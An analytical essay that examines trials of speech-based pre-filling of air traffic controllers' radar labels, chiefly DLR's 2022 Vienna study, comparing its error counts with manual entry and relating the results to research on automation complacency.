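# Whether speech-based pre-filling makes air traffic control safer when controllers must check the entries

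## How a spoken clearance reaches the controller's display

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by giving pilots clearances over the radio. A clearance is an instruction or permission, such as a new altitude, speed or heading. In many control centres, the controller must also enter each clearance into a computer by mouse or keyboard so that the radar screen shows what the aircraft should now be doing. With speech-based pre-filling, software extracts the clearance from the controller's speech and enters it in the right place on the screen, and the controller checks it. The software makes mistakes and controllers miss some of them, so whether this is safer than entering everything by hand is an open question. The answer depends a good deal on how the software turns speech into an entry.

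### The approach controller and the radar label

An approach controller takes over arriving aircraft from the en-route sectors, brings them down, slows them, lines them up for the runway and hands them to the tower. In the best-documented trial of pre-filling, held in autumn 2022 at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) in Braunschweig, twelve controllers from Austro Control, the Austrian air navigation service provider, did this job with simulated Vienna arrivals. They worked half of the runs with manual entry and half with pre-filling. *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding in Air Traffic Management* (Helmke and Ohneiser, 2024) reprints Nils Ahrenhold and colleagues' account of the trial.

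The radar label is the block of data beside each aircraft's symbol. In the Vienna set-up, its first line showed the callsign, the aircraft's name on the radio. The second line showed the flight level (altitude in hundreds of feet) and the ground speed, each next to its cleared value. The third showed the heading, waypoint and route. A fourth line, which included the rate of climb or descent, opened when the mouse passed over the label. Controllers could enter values in nine cells by clicking on a cell and picking from a drop-down menu.

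Some control rooms use electronic flight strips for the same purpose, in place of the paper strips controllers used to write on. Each strip holds fixed information, such as the callsign, planned route and wake turbulence category, as well as the cleared altitude, speed and course, which change during the flight.

Controllers speak a clearance to the pilot and also enter it into their system so that software can use it. Voice is still the main channel between ground and cockpit, although the idea of sending clearances by data link is more than thirty years old. An arrival manager, which plans the landing sequence, works better if it has the controller's latest instruction, and a conformance monitor can compare an aircraft's movements with its clearance. Some safety nets, which warn of conflicts or deviations, can also use the entry. Without it, software has to infer the controller's intention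 from the aircraft's movements. In *Air Traffic Controller Support by Speech Recognition*, Ohneiser, Helmke and colleagues put the resulting delay at up to 30 seconds. SESAR JU, the European partnership for air traffic management research, describes manual entry as additional workload for controllers who are already busy.

The amount of workload is less certain. The publisher's flyer for *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding in Air Traffic Management*, the journal issue behind Helmke and Ohneiser's volume, puts it at up to one third of controllers' working time. For a rough check, *The HAAWAII Framework for Automatic Speech Understanding of Air Traffic Communication*, by Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, reports 12,700 seconds of clicking with manual entry in the Vienna trial, which is about a quarter of the time in the 24 manual runs of 35 minutes each. During those runs, the controllers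 gave some 6,300 clearances that belonged in the label, or one every eight seconds. But the trial required them to enter every one, and they told the researchers that their usual system in Vienna does not, so pre-filling would save less time in their daily work.

### One utterance, step by step

*Ensuring Safety for Artificial-Intelligence-Based Automatic Speech Recognition in Air Traffic Control Environment* (Pinska-Chauvin, Helmke and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "lufthansa two seven victor descend flight level two hundred". The controller is telling Lufthansa flight 27V to descend to about 20,000 feet.

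The system must first detect where an utterance starts and stops. Controllers press a button to transmit, and the signal from that button marks both points. Without that signal, software must find the boundaries in the audio, and it can split an instruction in two at a short pause. Helmke and colleagues counted 259 such splits in 8,849 utterances from a Frankfurt simulation, and their software detected and rejoined 219 of them. Most of the splits it missed were inside the callsign.

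A speech-to-text model then turns the sound into words. It begins while the controller is still talking and revises the words as more sound arrives.

The software next extracts the meaning using an ontology, here a set of rules for writing an instruction in a fixed form whatever words the controller chose. According to DLR's *A mutual understanding*, 22 partners from 15 European countries agreed on such rules in 2018. Under these rules, the example becomes DLH27V DESCEND 200 FL. DLH is the code for Lufthansa, DESCEND is the type of command, 200 is the value and FL is the unit. A command can also have a qualifier (left or right) or a condition (keep this speed until four miles from the runway). Controllers do not always follow the standard phrases, so much of the work is mapping different wordings onto the same command.

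The software also checks the result against a list of callsigns in the relevant airspace, drawn from surveillance data. Producing this list is known as callsign prediction. In the Vienna system, both the speech-to-text model and the extraction step received the list, so it also affected which words were transcribed. If the speech-to-text model drops the "two" and outputs "lufthansa seven victor", the software can still identify the callsign as DLH27V, provided that DLH27V is in the sector and no other callsign there is similar.

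Other checks apply to the command itself. A pressure setting needs four digits, and a new radio frequency must be one that the sector uses. A single transmission should not tell the same aircraft to turn both left and right. The software also gives each extraction a plausibility score and can drop those below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of wrong commands but increases the number for which the system outputs nothing. Helmke and colleagues found the best compromise for whole commands at thresholds between 40% and 60%. Their measure penalised wrong output more than missing output because controllers mostly cared more about low error rates.

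Not all controllers share that preference. In a Spanish exercise that Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues describe, the system highlighted an aircraft only if it had recognised the complete callsign and found it in the flight plans. It never highlighted the wrong aircraft. The two controllers who took part still wanted it to recognise more callsigns, even if it occasionally got one wrong.

If DLH27V DESCEND 200 FL passes all these checks, the value 200 appears in the cleared flight level cell of that aircraft's label. The safety requirements in the same paper set a limit of one second after the end of the transmission for the callsign, and two seconds for the rest in 99.9% of utterances.

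### Counting the errors

Speech researchers usually report the word error rate, which is the number of words the system replaced, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. In the Vienna trial, the system made 3,712 errors in 118,816 words, a rate of 3.1%. The rate for individual controllers ranged from 0.7% to 8.2%, even though they all used the same system in the same airspace.

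Pre-filling accuracy needs to be measured in whole commands. The command recognition rate is the share of spoken commands that the system extracts correctly in every relevant part. The command error rate is the number of wrongly extracted commands divided by the number spoken. A rejection is a spoken command for which the system outputs nothing.

The example utterance has nine words. The table shows four invented cases in which the system gets one word wrong, so the word error rate is 11% in each.

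| Words the system produces | Command it extracts | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| lufthansa seven victor descend flight level two hundred | DLH27V DESCEND 200 FL, because no similar callsign is present | recognised |
| lufthansa two seven victor descend flight level one hundred | DLH27V DESCEND 100 FL | error: wrong altitude |
| lufthansa two five victor descend flight level two hundred | DLH25V DESCEND 200 FL, because that aircraft is also present | error: wrong aircraft |
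| lufthansa two seven victor and flight level two hundred | none, because the type of command is unclear | rejection |

Over these four utterances, the command recognition rate is 25%, the command error rate is 50% and the rejection rate is 25%. These rates add up to 100%, but if the system also extracted a command that nobody had spoken, that would count as a third error against the same four spoken commands and bring the total to 125%.

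The software can assign a clearance to the wrong aircraft. Helmke and colleagues describe a controller who said "lufthansa four four six", which the software recognised as "lufthansa four five six". No flight with that callsign was present, but DLH446 and DLH457 were, and each differed from the recognised callsign by one digit. The software wrongly chose DLH457 because the previous transmission, five seconds earlier, had been for that flight. The list of aircraft present is therefore less helpful when two callsigns are similar, and a rule that uses context sensibly in most cases can still pick the wrong flight.

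Speech recognition is weak on digits more generally. In the Vienna recordings, the word "two" was spoken 8,841 times and figured in 455 recognition errors, more than a third of which were confusions with "to". DLR contrasts a lost "good morning", which does no harm, with an error in "heading two six zero", where recognizing "two" as "three" changes west to north. With pre-filling, the pilot still hears the controller's own voice, so the error affects the label and any software that relies on it, but the aircraft may well fly the correct heading.

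In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, Chang, Guleria and colleagues (2026) tried to quantify such differences. Five tower controllers from Beijing rated how much it matters if a system omits or misunderstands each part of a ground-control message. On a scale from 0 to 1, the callsign scored 1.00, a runway 0.95, a radio frequency 0.30 and a greeting 0.05. Altitude and heading were not on the list, though an approach controller would presumably rate them highly too. Five raters is a small sample, but a larger panel would be unlikely to rank greetings above callsigns.

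### What knowledge of the aircraft present adds

Ahrenhold and colleagues ran their software on the Vienna recordings with and without the list of callsigns. They also ran it on perfect transcripts instead of the speech-to-text output, which separates transcription errors from errors in interpreting the words.

| Input | Callsign list | Command recognition rate | Command error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
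| Speech-to-text output | yes | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Speech-to-text output | no | 66.9% | 22.1% |
| Perfect transcript | yes | 99.1% | 0.4% |
| Perfect transcript | no | 80.6% | 14.4% |

Without the list, wrong commands become nearly eight times as frequent. Even with every word correct (last row), the system gets one command in seven wrong if it does not know which aircraft are there, because controllers shorten and vary callsigns. Helmke and Ohneiser give the example of British Airways flight BAW486, which may be "speed bird four eight six", "british airways four eight six" or just "speed bird six". The last form identifies an aircraft only if one knows the candidates, so better speech recognition alone would not replace the list.

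The callsign list has to be complete. In the Vienna simulation, only 0.02% of the callsigns that received a command were missing from it. The list was also short, averaging 21 aircraft, because the scenario left out departures and overflights. In recordings from live operations, Helmke and colleagues found 4.1% missing for London and 5.5% for Icelandic en-route airspace, where the surveillance data lacked all of one airline's flights. The London list averaged 51 callsigns. Using the list still improved recognition markedly in both places, though the gain may not be the same size as in the simulation.

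The results of the same trial are often given as 92.5% recognised and 2.4% wrong, instead of 92.1% and 2.8%. The first pair comes from counting a command as correct if its callsign, type and value are right, ignoring units, qualifiers and conditions because the label did not use them. The choice matters slightly because the safety requirements are a recognition rate above 85% and an error rate below 2.5%, and the system met the error requirement only on this narrower count.

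### What the controller sees and can do

Recognised values appeared in purple in the Vienna label, and the label's top line showed a green mark for accepting them and a yellow one for rejecting them. One click on the green mark confirmed all the purple values, which then turned light green like the other clearances. To correct a value, the controller opened the drop-down menu as in manual entry. If the controller did nothing, the system accepted the values after ten seconds.

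These options apply when the right aircraft's label shows a wrong value. After a rejection, no purple value appears, so the controller has to notice that it is missing, remember the clearance and enter it by hand. A wrong callsign is even harder to deal with, because the right aircraft's label stays unchanged and a value appears beside another aircraft, possibly in a part of the screen that the controller is not watching. Controllers in the trial named wrong system inputs, especially those with a wrong callsign, as a source of high workload. They corrected only about half of the commands that the system had failed to pre-fill correctly.

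### Recognition accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The Vienna figures are for software from 2022, and speech recognition has changed since. Recent papers mostly report tests on public collections of recordings, and their results depend heavily on the kind of recording.

Speech recognition has little room left to improve on clean speech. Chung (2026), in *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs*, adapted a language model that takes audio directly as input and reached a word error rate of 1.18% on ATCOSIM, a collection of simulated controller speech. Adapted versions of Whisper, OpenAI's open speech model, had already reached 1.19% in 2024, according to *ASTRA* (2026), a paper on a training simulator for controllers. But Chung's error rate was 16.70% on real radio recordings from Czech airspace.

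Other studies of real radio report similar or higher error rates. *Can YouTube Stream Recordings Improve Speech Recognition for Air Traffic Control?* (Wüstenbecker, Ohneiser and Kleinert, 2026) describes a small model trained entirely on automatic transcripts of hobbyists' online flight simulations. Its word error rate on ATCO2, a collection of operational recordings, was 21.1%, against 35.6% for published baselines trained on smaller sets of manual transcripts. The adapted Whisper models that *ASTRA* cites did better on ATCO2, at 16.74%, but the YouTube method needs no control-room transcripts, which are expensive and hard to obtain.

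A pre-filling system may get fewer than one word in six wrong, because it needs only the controller's side of the conversation. Several of these recordings also contain pilots, who speak from noisy cockpits over a noisy channel. In recordings from live operations, the system of Helmke and colleagues, trained on local speech, had word error rates of 1.8% for London controllers and 3.1% for Icelandic ones. The rates for pilots were 4.6% and 6.2%.

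Local adaptation seems to matter most. Park and Yang (2026), in *An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation*, tested Whisper on transmissions from Daytona Beach airport in Florida. Without adaptation, its word error rate was 66.84%. Training on 673 local transmissions reduced this to 26.09%, and adding 288 synthetic ones reduced it to 21.88%. But after the synthetic transmissions were added, the number of transmissions with the full callsign transcribed correctly fell from 79 to 76 out of 133. That drop is too small to show that synthetic speech makes callsign recognition worse, but it does show that word error rate can fall by four points without improving recognition of the callsign, the most important part of the message.

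It is harder to judge from recent work how well models extract commands. On a held-out test, Chung's model had an F1 score of 0.955 for callsigns, but only 0.667 for command types and 0.674 for values (F1 accounts for both missed and false extractions, and 1 is perfect). It got every element right in 21 of 56 samples. Chung mainly blames inconsistent labelling of the test data, and some of the examples are convincing. In one, the model lost credit for "one four knots" because the reference had "at one four knots". But the scores on the training data were 0.976 and 0.990, so the model also seems to have had trouble with phrases that were not in its training data. The sample is too small to conclude much more.

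General-purpose language models without special training usually fail to get both the type of action and all its critical details right. Chang and colleagues gave eleven of them correct transcripts of ground-control messages from Singapore. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, succeeded in 42% of cases, and most of the others in 10% to 26%. When an unadapted Whisper model produced the transcripts and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini extracted the details, the success rate was practically zero. The models had no list of aircraft present and no examples of local phraseology, so these results are weak evidence of how well a purpose-built system with a newer model could do.

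Such a system takes work to keep accurate because controllers, airlines and waypoints change. In *DLR--Skyguide Cooperation Speech Understanding Results for Skyguide Voice Recordings*, Helmke, Ohneiser and colleagues (2025) applied the models built for Vienna to more than 4,000 utterances from Zurich, focusing on new speakers, waypoints and airline names. The recent benchmark papers did not test a pre-filling system with working controllers, so the 2022 trial is still the main source on what happens when people have to check the entries.

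## The case that pre-filling is safer than manual entry

In the Vienna trial, 11.6% of entries were wrong or missing when controllers entered everything by mouse. When the system pre-filled the entries and the same controllers checked them, 3.4% were wrong or missing, even though the controllers corrected only about half of the system's errors and omissions. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues conclude that pre-filling improved safety.

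### The argument from the manual baseline

On this view, pre-filling should be judged against the labels controllers actually enter by hand, not against perfect ones. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues do not think any system can combine a zero error rate with a useful recognition rate, and they point out that people make errors too. They advise against concentrating research on raising the recognition rate from 92.5% to 95% or 99.9%, and care more about how well the controller and the software work as a team.

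Similarly, under European safety assessment, anyone who changes an air traffic control system has to show that it will be at least as safe as before. If manual entry already leaves many labels wrong, pre-filling can leave some wrong and still meet that standard.

Pre-filling may be safer because it can update the label even when the controller forgets to. If a controller gives a clearance, turns to the next aircraft and forgets the label, manual entry leaves it out of date. With pre-filling, the system's value stands after ten seconds, and it is right more than nine times out of ten, so forgetting does damage only when the system has also made a mistake. However, the system can enter values that no controller would have entered, because it misrecognises a word or selects the wrong aircraft. Pre-filling reduces errors overall if it prevents more omissions than it adds wrong values, and researchers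 can count both.

Controllers in live operations have found it hard to keep up with manual entry. *Increasing ATM Efficiency with Assistant Based Speech Recognition* (Helmke, Ohneiser and colleagues, 2017) describes how Austro Control replaced paper strips with a system that shows everything on the radar screen. Each instruction then required at least one click in exactly the right place. In the first months, controllers sometimes struggled to make all the inputs in dense traffic. They had less spare capacity, and Austro Control had to open additional sectors in bad weather. It joined DLR's speech recognition project at the end of 2014 because it hoped speech would solve this problem.

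### How the Vienna trial counted errors

*Validating Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding for Pre-Filling Radar Labels* (Ahrenhold, Helmke and Muehlhausen, 2023) gives the most detailed account of the trial. The twelve controllers were 25 to 44 years old and had between one and twenty years' experience, with an average of eight. Each worked alone, handling all arrivals to one runway from the edge of the approach area to the final approach. There were no emergencies, runway closures or bad weather.

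Each controller worked four 35-minute runs. They worked once by mouse and once with pre-filling at 30 arrivals an hour, and did the same at 42. This gives 24 runs, or 14 hours of traffic, for each method. At 42 arrivals an hour the traffic was very heavy, with controllers and simulated pilots together occupying the radio frequency 70% of the time.

People improve during a day on an unfamiliar simulator, so the order of the runs could distort the comparison. Controllers who began with pre-filling used the mouse for their second and third runs and pre-filling again for their last, and the others did the reverse. The researchers wanted an even split, but one run failed and they had to repeat it, so seven controllers began with pre-filling and five with the mouse. To correct for practice, they calculated how much the whole group changed between its first and second runs at the same traffic level.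 They then shifted every first-run value by half of that change and every second-run value by half in the opposite direction.

This correction mattered a lot for the questionnaires. At the lower traffic level, the controllers' ratings of their own effort fell by 2.08 points out of ten between the first and second runs, while the uncorrected difference between the two methods was 0.58 points. The correction hardly affected the label errors, changing no count by more than about one.

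Counting the errors was difficult because an observer in the room could not keep track of what every label cell should contain at every moment. People who transcribe speech after hearing it once typically get 4% to 11% of the words wrong, which is as high as the error rates the researchers wanted to measure.

The team used recordings instead. The simulator logged every click that changed a cell. After the trial, the team transcribed all the controllers' transmissions by hand and marked the commands in them. They then ran these commands through the software that fills the labels to produce a record of the correct contents. A program compared this record with the labels' actual contents during the run, and the team could repeat the comparison whenever they found a mistake in the transcripts.

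The comparison reveals two kinds of error. A missing entry is a spoken command whose value is not in the label, and an added entry is a value in the label that the controller did not speak. The residual error rate used here is the total number of these errors divided by the number of spoken commands that belonged in the label.

This method is good mainly because it treats manual entry and pre-filling alike, measuring what was left in the label whether the controller or the software entered it. It also gives every error the same weight, so a wrong altitude counts no more than a missing route. The people who ran the trial and counted the errors also built the speech recognition system, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

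### The time saved

Controllers spent about 12,700 seconds on manual entry in the mouse runs and 405 seconds in the pre-filling runs. *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding for Radar Label Maintenance Support Increases Safety* (Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, 2023), the conference paper that first reported the trial, gives 12,800 seconds for the mouse runs, a negligible difference. Clicks that put a new value in a cell fell from 5,367 to 126. By these figures, a correction took slightly longer than a normal entry, about 3.2 seconds compared with 2.4, but there were very few corrections.

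The 405 seconds cover only the work with the mouse. Controllers also spend time checking purple values that turn out to be correct. When Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues (2024) allow for this in *Safety and Workload Benefits of Automatic Speech Understanding for Radar Label Updates*, the saving falls from 97% of the time to "more than one third". If a third is the lower limit, they allowed at most about 1.3 seconds to check each command. That seems reasonable for a glance at a label, and it makes the saving much smaller than the often-quoted factor of 31 suggests.

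The only safety claim in the 2024 paper's abstract is that there were fewer wrong or missing inputs with speech recognition than without it. The abstract does not repeat the claim that they fell by a particular factor.

### Two counts of the same runs

The figures of 11.6% and 3.4% come from the first count, which Ahrenhold and colleagues reprint cell by cell. In the mouse runs, 628 entries were missing and 108 were added. The total of 736 is 11.6% of the about 6,320 commands the controllers gave that belonged in the label. In the pre-filling runs, 147 entries were missing and 72 were added, and the total of 219 is 3.4% of 6,384 such commands.

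Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues give the same percentages but a different number of manual errors, 617 out of 6,320, which would be 9.8%. The cell-by-cell figures do produce 11.6%, so the 617 is probably a mistake or a count of something narrower.

Ahrenhold and colleagues then counted again, with rules that better reflect how controllers work in Vienna. They made three main changes:

- A wrong value now counts once. If the controller said 250 knots and the label showed 240, the first count recorded a missing 250 and an added 240. The recount records only the missing 250.
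- A missing altitude of 2,600 feet no longer counts. Aircraft join the final approach at this altitude, and controllers do not instruct it separately after clearing an aircraft for the instrument landing system (ILS), the radio beams that lead to the runway.
- A heading that the controller gives together with an ILS clearance no longer needs an entry. The aircraft flies this heading only until it meets the beam.

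After the recount, the mouse runs had 380 missing and 65 added entries, or 445 out of 6,317 (7.0%). The pre-filling runs had 130 missing and 68 added, or 198 out of 6,384 (3.1%). Controllers left about 32 errors an hour in the labels when working by mouse and about 14 with pre-filling.

Almost all of the change is on the manual side, and most of it comes from the rule about headings. The recount reduced the number of missing headings in the mouse runs from 351 to 108. Controllers using the mouse had left out headings that would be obsolete a minute later, whereas the software entered them because it enters everything it recognises. The recount is better because the first count treated these sensible omissions as errors. The researchers deserve credit for publishing it, since it weakens their own result. However, they still write in their article's conclusion that errors fell "from 11% to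 4%", so readers who skip to the conclusion will see only the older, more flattering comparison.

The choice of count also affects how much depends on the controllers' checking. The system failed to pre-fill about 7.5% of commands correctly. If nobody had checked the labels, pre-filling would probably still have done better than manual entry on the first count, but it would have done slightly worse on the recount.

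### Results for each cell

In each column of the recount below, the first number is missing entries and the second is added entries, out of the number of commands for that cell.

| Cell | Entered by mouse | Pre-filled |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 58 + 11 of 1,950 (3.5%) | 19 + 15 of 1,978 (1.7%) |
| Speed | 70 + 15 of 1,102 (7.7%) | 17 + 2 of 1,183 (1.6%) |
| Heading | 108 + 4 of 936 (12.0%) | 13 + 10 of 894 (2.6%) |
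| Waypoint | 29 + 11 of 598 (6.7%) | 18 + 24 of 604 (7.0%) |
| Transition (arrival route) | 90 + 11 of 301 (33.6%) | 22 + 1 of 289 (8.0%) |
| Rate of descent | 13 + 2 of 63 (23.8%) | 6 + 0 of 64 (9.4%) |
| Approach clearance and frequency | 13 + 12 of 1,367 (1.8%) | 34 + 15 of 1,372 (3.6%) |
| All cells | 380 + 65 of 6,317 (7.0%) | 130 + 68 of 6,384 (3.1%) |

The columns do not add up exactly, because the correction for practice produces fractions, which the researchers rounded.

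Altitude errors halved and speed errors fell by almost four fifths. The researchers found no pattern in the speeds that controllers failed to enter by mouse, and they assume the controllers were too busy. In a paired test, which compares each controller's results with and without pre-filling, the probability of so large an improvement arising by chance was below 0.1% for both altitude and speed. It was far smaller for all cells together, which suggests that most of the controllers improved, not just one or two.

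Waypoint entries did not improve. Pre-filling reduced the number of missing waypoints from 29 to 18 but raised the number of added ones from 11 to 24. The software recognised waypoint commands almost as often as speed commands (87% against 89%), so recognition accuracy alone cannot explain why speed entries improved so much and waypoint entries did not.

The published test for this cell gives a 5.1% probability of an improvement by chance, which is nearly significant, even though total waypoint errors rose from 40 to 42. The test probably covered only missing entries. If so, the very small probabilities for the other cells and for the total also apply to missing entries, not added ones.

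Errors in approach clearances and frequency changes rose from 25 with manual entry to 49 with pre-filling, and the test indicates a real deterioration. These values were in the label's hidden fourth line. A controller who enters an approach clearance by hand has to open that line and so sees its contents. With pre-filling, the controller need not open it, so a missing value can easily go unnoticed. Ahrenhold and colleagues write that this deviation was an intended part of the experiment's design. Results for rate of descent, which was in the same line, improved, but there were only about 60 such commands for each method, too few to conclude much.

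Added entries did not fall overall, with 65 using the mouse and 68 using pre-filling, about 1% of commands in both cases. They became rarer in the speed and transition cells and more common in the altitude, heading and waypoint cells. The whole improvement is therefore in entries classed as missing in the recount, which fell from 6.0% to 2.0% of commands.

Some of these "missing" entries are wrong values, because the recount classes a 240 entered in place of a 250 as missing. The published tables do not show how many there were, but they allow a rough estimate. The first count also recorded each wrong value as an added entry, so the drop in added entries between the two counts is an upper limit on the number of wrong values. According to the article, added entries fell by five with pre-filling, from 73 to 68, and by 80 with the mouse, from 145 to 65. However, the mouse cells in the first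 count add up to only 108, which would give a fall of 43. On either figure, most of the missing entries in the mouse runs were truly missing.

Added entries, which are values that nobody gave, made up about a seventh of all errors with the mouse and about a third with pre-filling. Pre-filling leaves fewer errors on the screen overall, but whether that makes it safer depends on how dangerous each kind of error is, which the error counts don't measure.

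### Was the manual baseline fair?

The argument depends on the manual error rate, and there are reasons to think the trial overstated that rate for Vienna.

The controllers do not enter transitions in their own system, and Ahrenhold and colleagues explain the missing headings in the same way. Missing transitions and headings account for nearly half of all the errors in the mouse runs. It is not surprising that people forget an entry they never make at work, and it would be odd to call their normal practice unsafe because of these errors.

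Leaving out headings and transitions gives a comparison closer to current practice:

- **By mouse:** 69 altitude errors, 85 speed, 40 waypoint, 15 rate of descent, and 25 approach clearance and frequency make 234 errors in 5,080 commands, or 4.6%.
- **With pre-filling:** 34, 19, 42, 6 and 49 errors in the same cells make 150 errors in 5,201 commands, or 2.9%.

Manual entry has 3.4 times the error rate of pre-filling on the first count, 2.3 times on the recount and 1.6 times when headings and transitions are left out. The remaining advantage depends largely on the speed cell, which accounts for 66 of the 84 errors by which the two methods differ. The researchers published significance tests only for each cell and for the total, so there is none for the comparison without headings and transitions.

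Even 4.6% may be too high an estimate for manual entry in daily work. The count leaves out headings and transitions, but controllers still spent 788 of the 5,367 clicks in the mouse runs on them, and a controller who is busy entering a transition may forget a speed. The display was also unfamiliar. Controllers complained about the number of clicks it needed and about differences from the system they use in Vienna, and some had more traffic than they were used to handling alone. All of this makes omissions more likely, and it probably affects manual entry more than pre-filling because manual entry takes many more clicks.

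Other features of the trial also put pre-filling at a disadvantage. The controllers had only part of a training run and two measured runs to get used to it. The software had some obvious bugs, and when the researchers fixed them and reprocessed the same recordings, the recognition rate rose from 92.5% to 93.4% and the command error rate fell from 2.4% to 1.7%. The hidden line is also easy to change. If pre-filling had left only as many errors in the approach clearance and frequency cell as manual entry did, its error rate in the smaller comparison would have been 2.4% instead of 2.9%.

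Ahrenhold and colleagues answer the main objection by pointing out that Austro Control itself designed the experiment and the display so that controllers had to enter everything, including transitions. They also think that air traffic control will need every command in digital form so that other software can use it, and they strongly recommend that service providers move in this direction. Controllers could then no longer leave some cells empty, as they do today, and the fair comparison would be 7.0% against 3.1%.

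This is a reasonable reply for a control centre that intends to require complete labels. Pre-filling looks like a much better way to get them than more manual entry. Controllers failed to enter one third of transitions correctly by hand, which shows how badly manual entry might go. But this argument is about a future way of working. For a centre that is content with its current entries, the smaller comparison is more relevant, and there the trial supports only a modest improvement.

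### The Düsseldorf trial

DLR had found a similar difference seven years earlier. In November and December 2015, four controllers from the German service provider DFS and four from Austro Control handled simulated arrivals at Düsseldorf. In one scenario, they worked the whole approach for an hour, with about 35 arrivals, a five-minute runway closure and an emergency flight. In the other, they worked only the final approach for 45 minutes, at a rate of 60 arrivals an hour, which was more than the runway could legally take.

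Helmke and colleagues transcribed all the clearances and counted those that neither the controller nor the software had entered. In the whole-approach scenario, 12.1% were missing with mouse entry and 4.9% with pre-filling. In the final-approach scenario, the figures were 6.7% and 4.4%. The first difference was statistically significant (p = 0.019), but the second was not (p = 0.093).

Results varied widely between controllers. In the whole-approach scenario, two of the eight controllers failed to enter about a quarter of their clearances by mouse, while the other six missed between 6% and 10%. Without those two, the average share missed would be 8.0% with the mouse and 5.1% with pre-filling. Both used the mouse first, so lack of practice may have contributed, although the difference between the two methods remained after the researchers corrected for order. One controller missed slightly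 more with pre-filling than by mouse in this scenario, and three did so in the final-approach scenario.

The trial counted only missing clearances, so it supports the finding that pre-filling prevents omissions but does not show whether it leaves more wrong values in the label. The trial's speech recognition was good for the time. *Reducing Controller Workload with Automatic Speech Recognition* (Helmke, Ohneiser and colleagues, 2016) reports a command error rate below 2% for the system.

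In Düsseldorf, pre-filling cut the share of time controllers spent on the labels from about 30% with the mouse to 10%, a factor of three compared with 31 in Vienna. The Düsseldorf figures include the time for confirming values, which probably explains part of the difference. They also fit better with the more cautious estimate in the 2024 paper, although the two measure slightly different things.

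DLR's later work includes *Supporting Simulation Pilots by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* (Helmke, Shetty and colleagues, 2024). Simulation pilots play the cockpit crews and enter the clearances they hear so that the simulated aircraft follow them. Helping them is useful for running simulators, but their job is different from a controller's, so this work does not show how well controllers maintain their labels.

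### When the speech recognition is not good enough

A trial between Düsseldorf and Vienna shows how much the argument depends on the software. In 2019, four controllers from Prague and two from Vienna tested pre-filling on a radar display made by Thales, a large supplier of air traffic control systems. *Reducing Controller Workload by Automatic Speech Recognition Assisted Radar Label Maintenance*, by Kleinert, Helmke and colleagues, describes the trial. The team used a commercial speech recogniser with a standard language package for British speakers and had not trained it on Czech or Austrian accents.

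The command recognition rate ranged from 31% to 82%, depending on the controller. Without further checks, between 14.7% and 22.6% of commands were recognized incorrectly. The researchers therefore checked each result against a list of commands plausible at that moment and withheld any that were not on it. This reduced the error rate to between 4.8% and 6.6%, still about twice the limit of 2.5%.

The system did not meet most of the safety objectives. The controllers found that correcting wrong entries took too much of their capacity even in medium traffic. The system was also slow, because it started to process an utterance only when the controller released the transmit button. Controllers often assumed that it had recognised nothing and began to enter the value themselves, and the pre-filled value appeared while they were doing so. When this happens, pre-filling adds to the work of manual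 entry.

Kleinert and colleagues concluded that no recognition is better than a wrong recognition. If the system outputs nothing, the controller enters the value manually as usual, whereas a wrong value creates extra work. They did not count the errors left in the labels, so their trial cannot be compared with the Vienna figures of 7.0% and 3.1%. Manual entry would have been just as imperfect in 2019, but that was not enough to make pre-filling acceptable.

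## The case that people are poor checkers of machine output

The qualified, experienced controllers in the Vienna trial corrected only about half of the commands that the system had failed to pre-fill correctly, even though they had spoken the right values a few seconds earlier. Researchers in human factors, who study how people work with machines, have found for decades that people who supervise a mostly reliable machine miss many of its failures. If this applies to pre-filling, practice may not help controllers catch many more failures, and they may even catch a smaller share as the software improves.

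### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about process plants and flight decks, but her argument applies to automation in general. Designers automate a task because they regard the human operator as unreliable. They then leave the operator whatever they could not automate, which usually includes watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are often worse at watching and taking over than at doing the original task themselves.

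Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies of vigilance, such as Mackworth's in 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators can rely on an alarm instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, and Bainbridge thought that operators would not monitor equipment that had worked acceptably for a long time. She also doubted the classic remedy of making operators log the readings, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

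She also objected that when a computer makes decisions because human judgement is not good enough, a human monitor has no sound basis for overruling it. This objection does not apply to pre-filling, because the controller knows what the value should be.

The vigilance finding doesn't fit pre-filling very well either, at least for now, because it concerns displays where very little happens. The Vienna system failed on about 7.5% of commands, or 34 an hour, which is one every 105 seconds. If developers reduced the failure rate to 1%, a controller with the same traffic would meet one failure about every 13 minutes, and the comparison with vigilance tasks would be much closer.

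Bainbridge also cites a study by Ephrath (1980) in which performance was worse with computer support. The operators made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer added to their workload. Similarly, in the 2019 trial with the Thales display, controllers began to type values that the slow software was about to enter.

*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper with few numbers of its own. Most of the experiments testing its claims about monitoring came in the following two decades.

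### Constant reliability and competing tasks

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system that is usually right. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence of how it affects performance. Forty people worked on a flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to detect those themselves. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

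After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine had changing reliability. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or changing.

So people can see these failures when they have nothing else to do, but approach controllers always have other tasks, and in heavy traffic the next clearance is often due before they have checked the last one.

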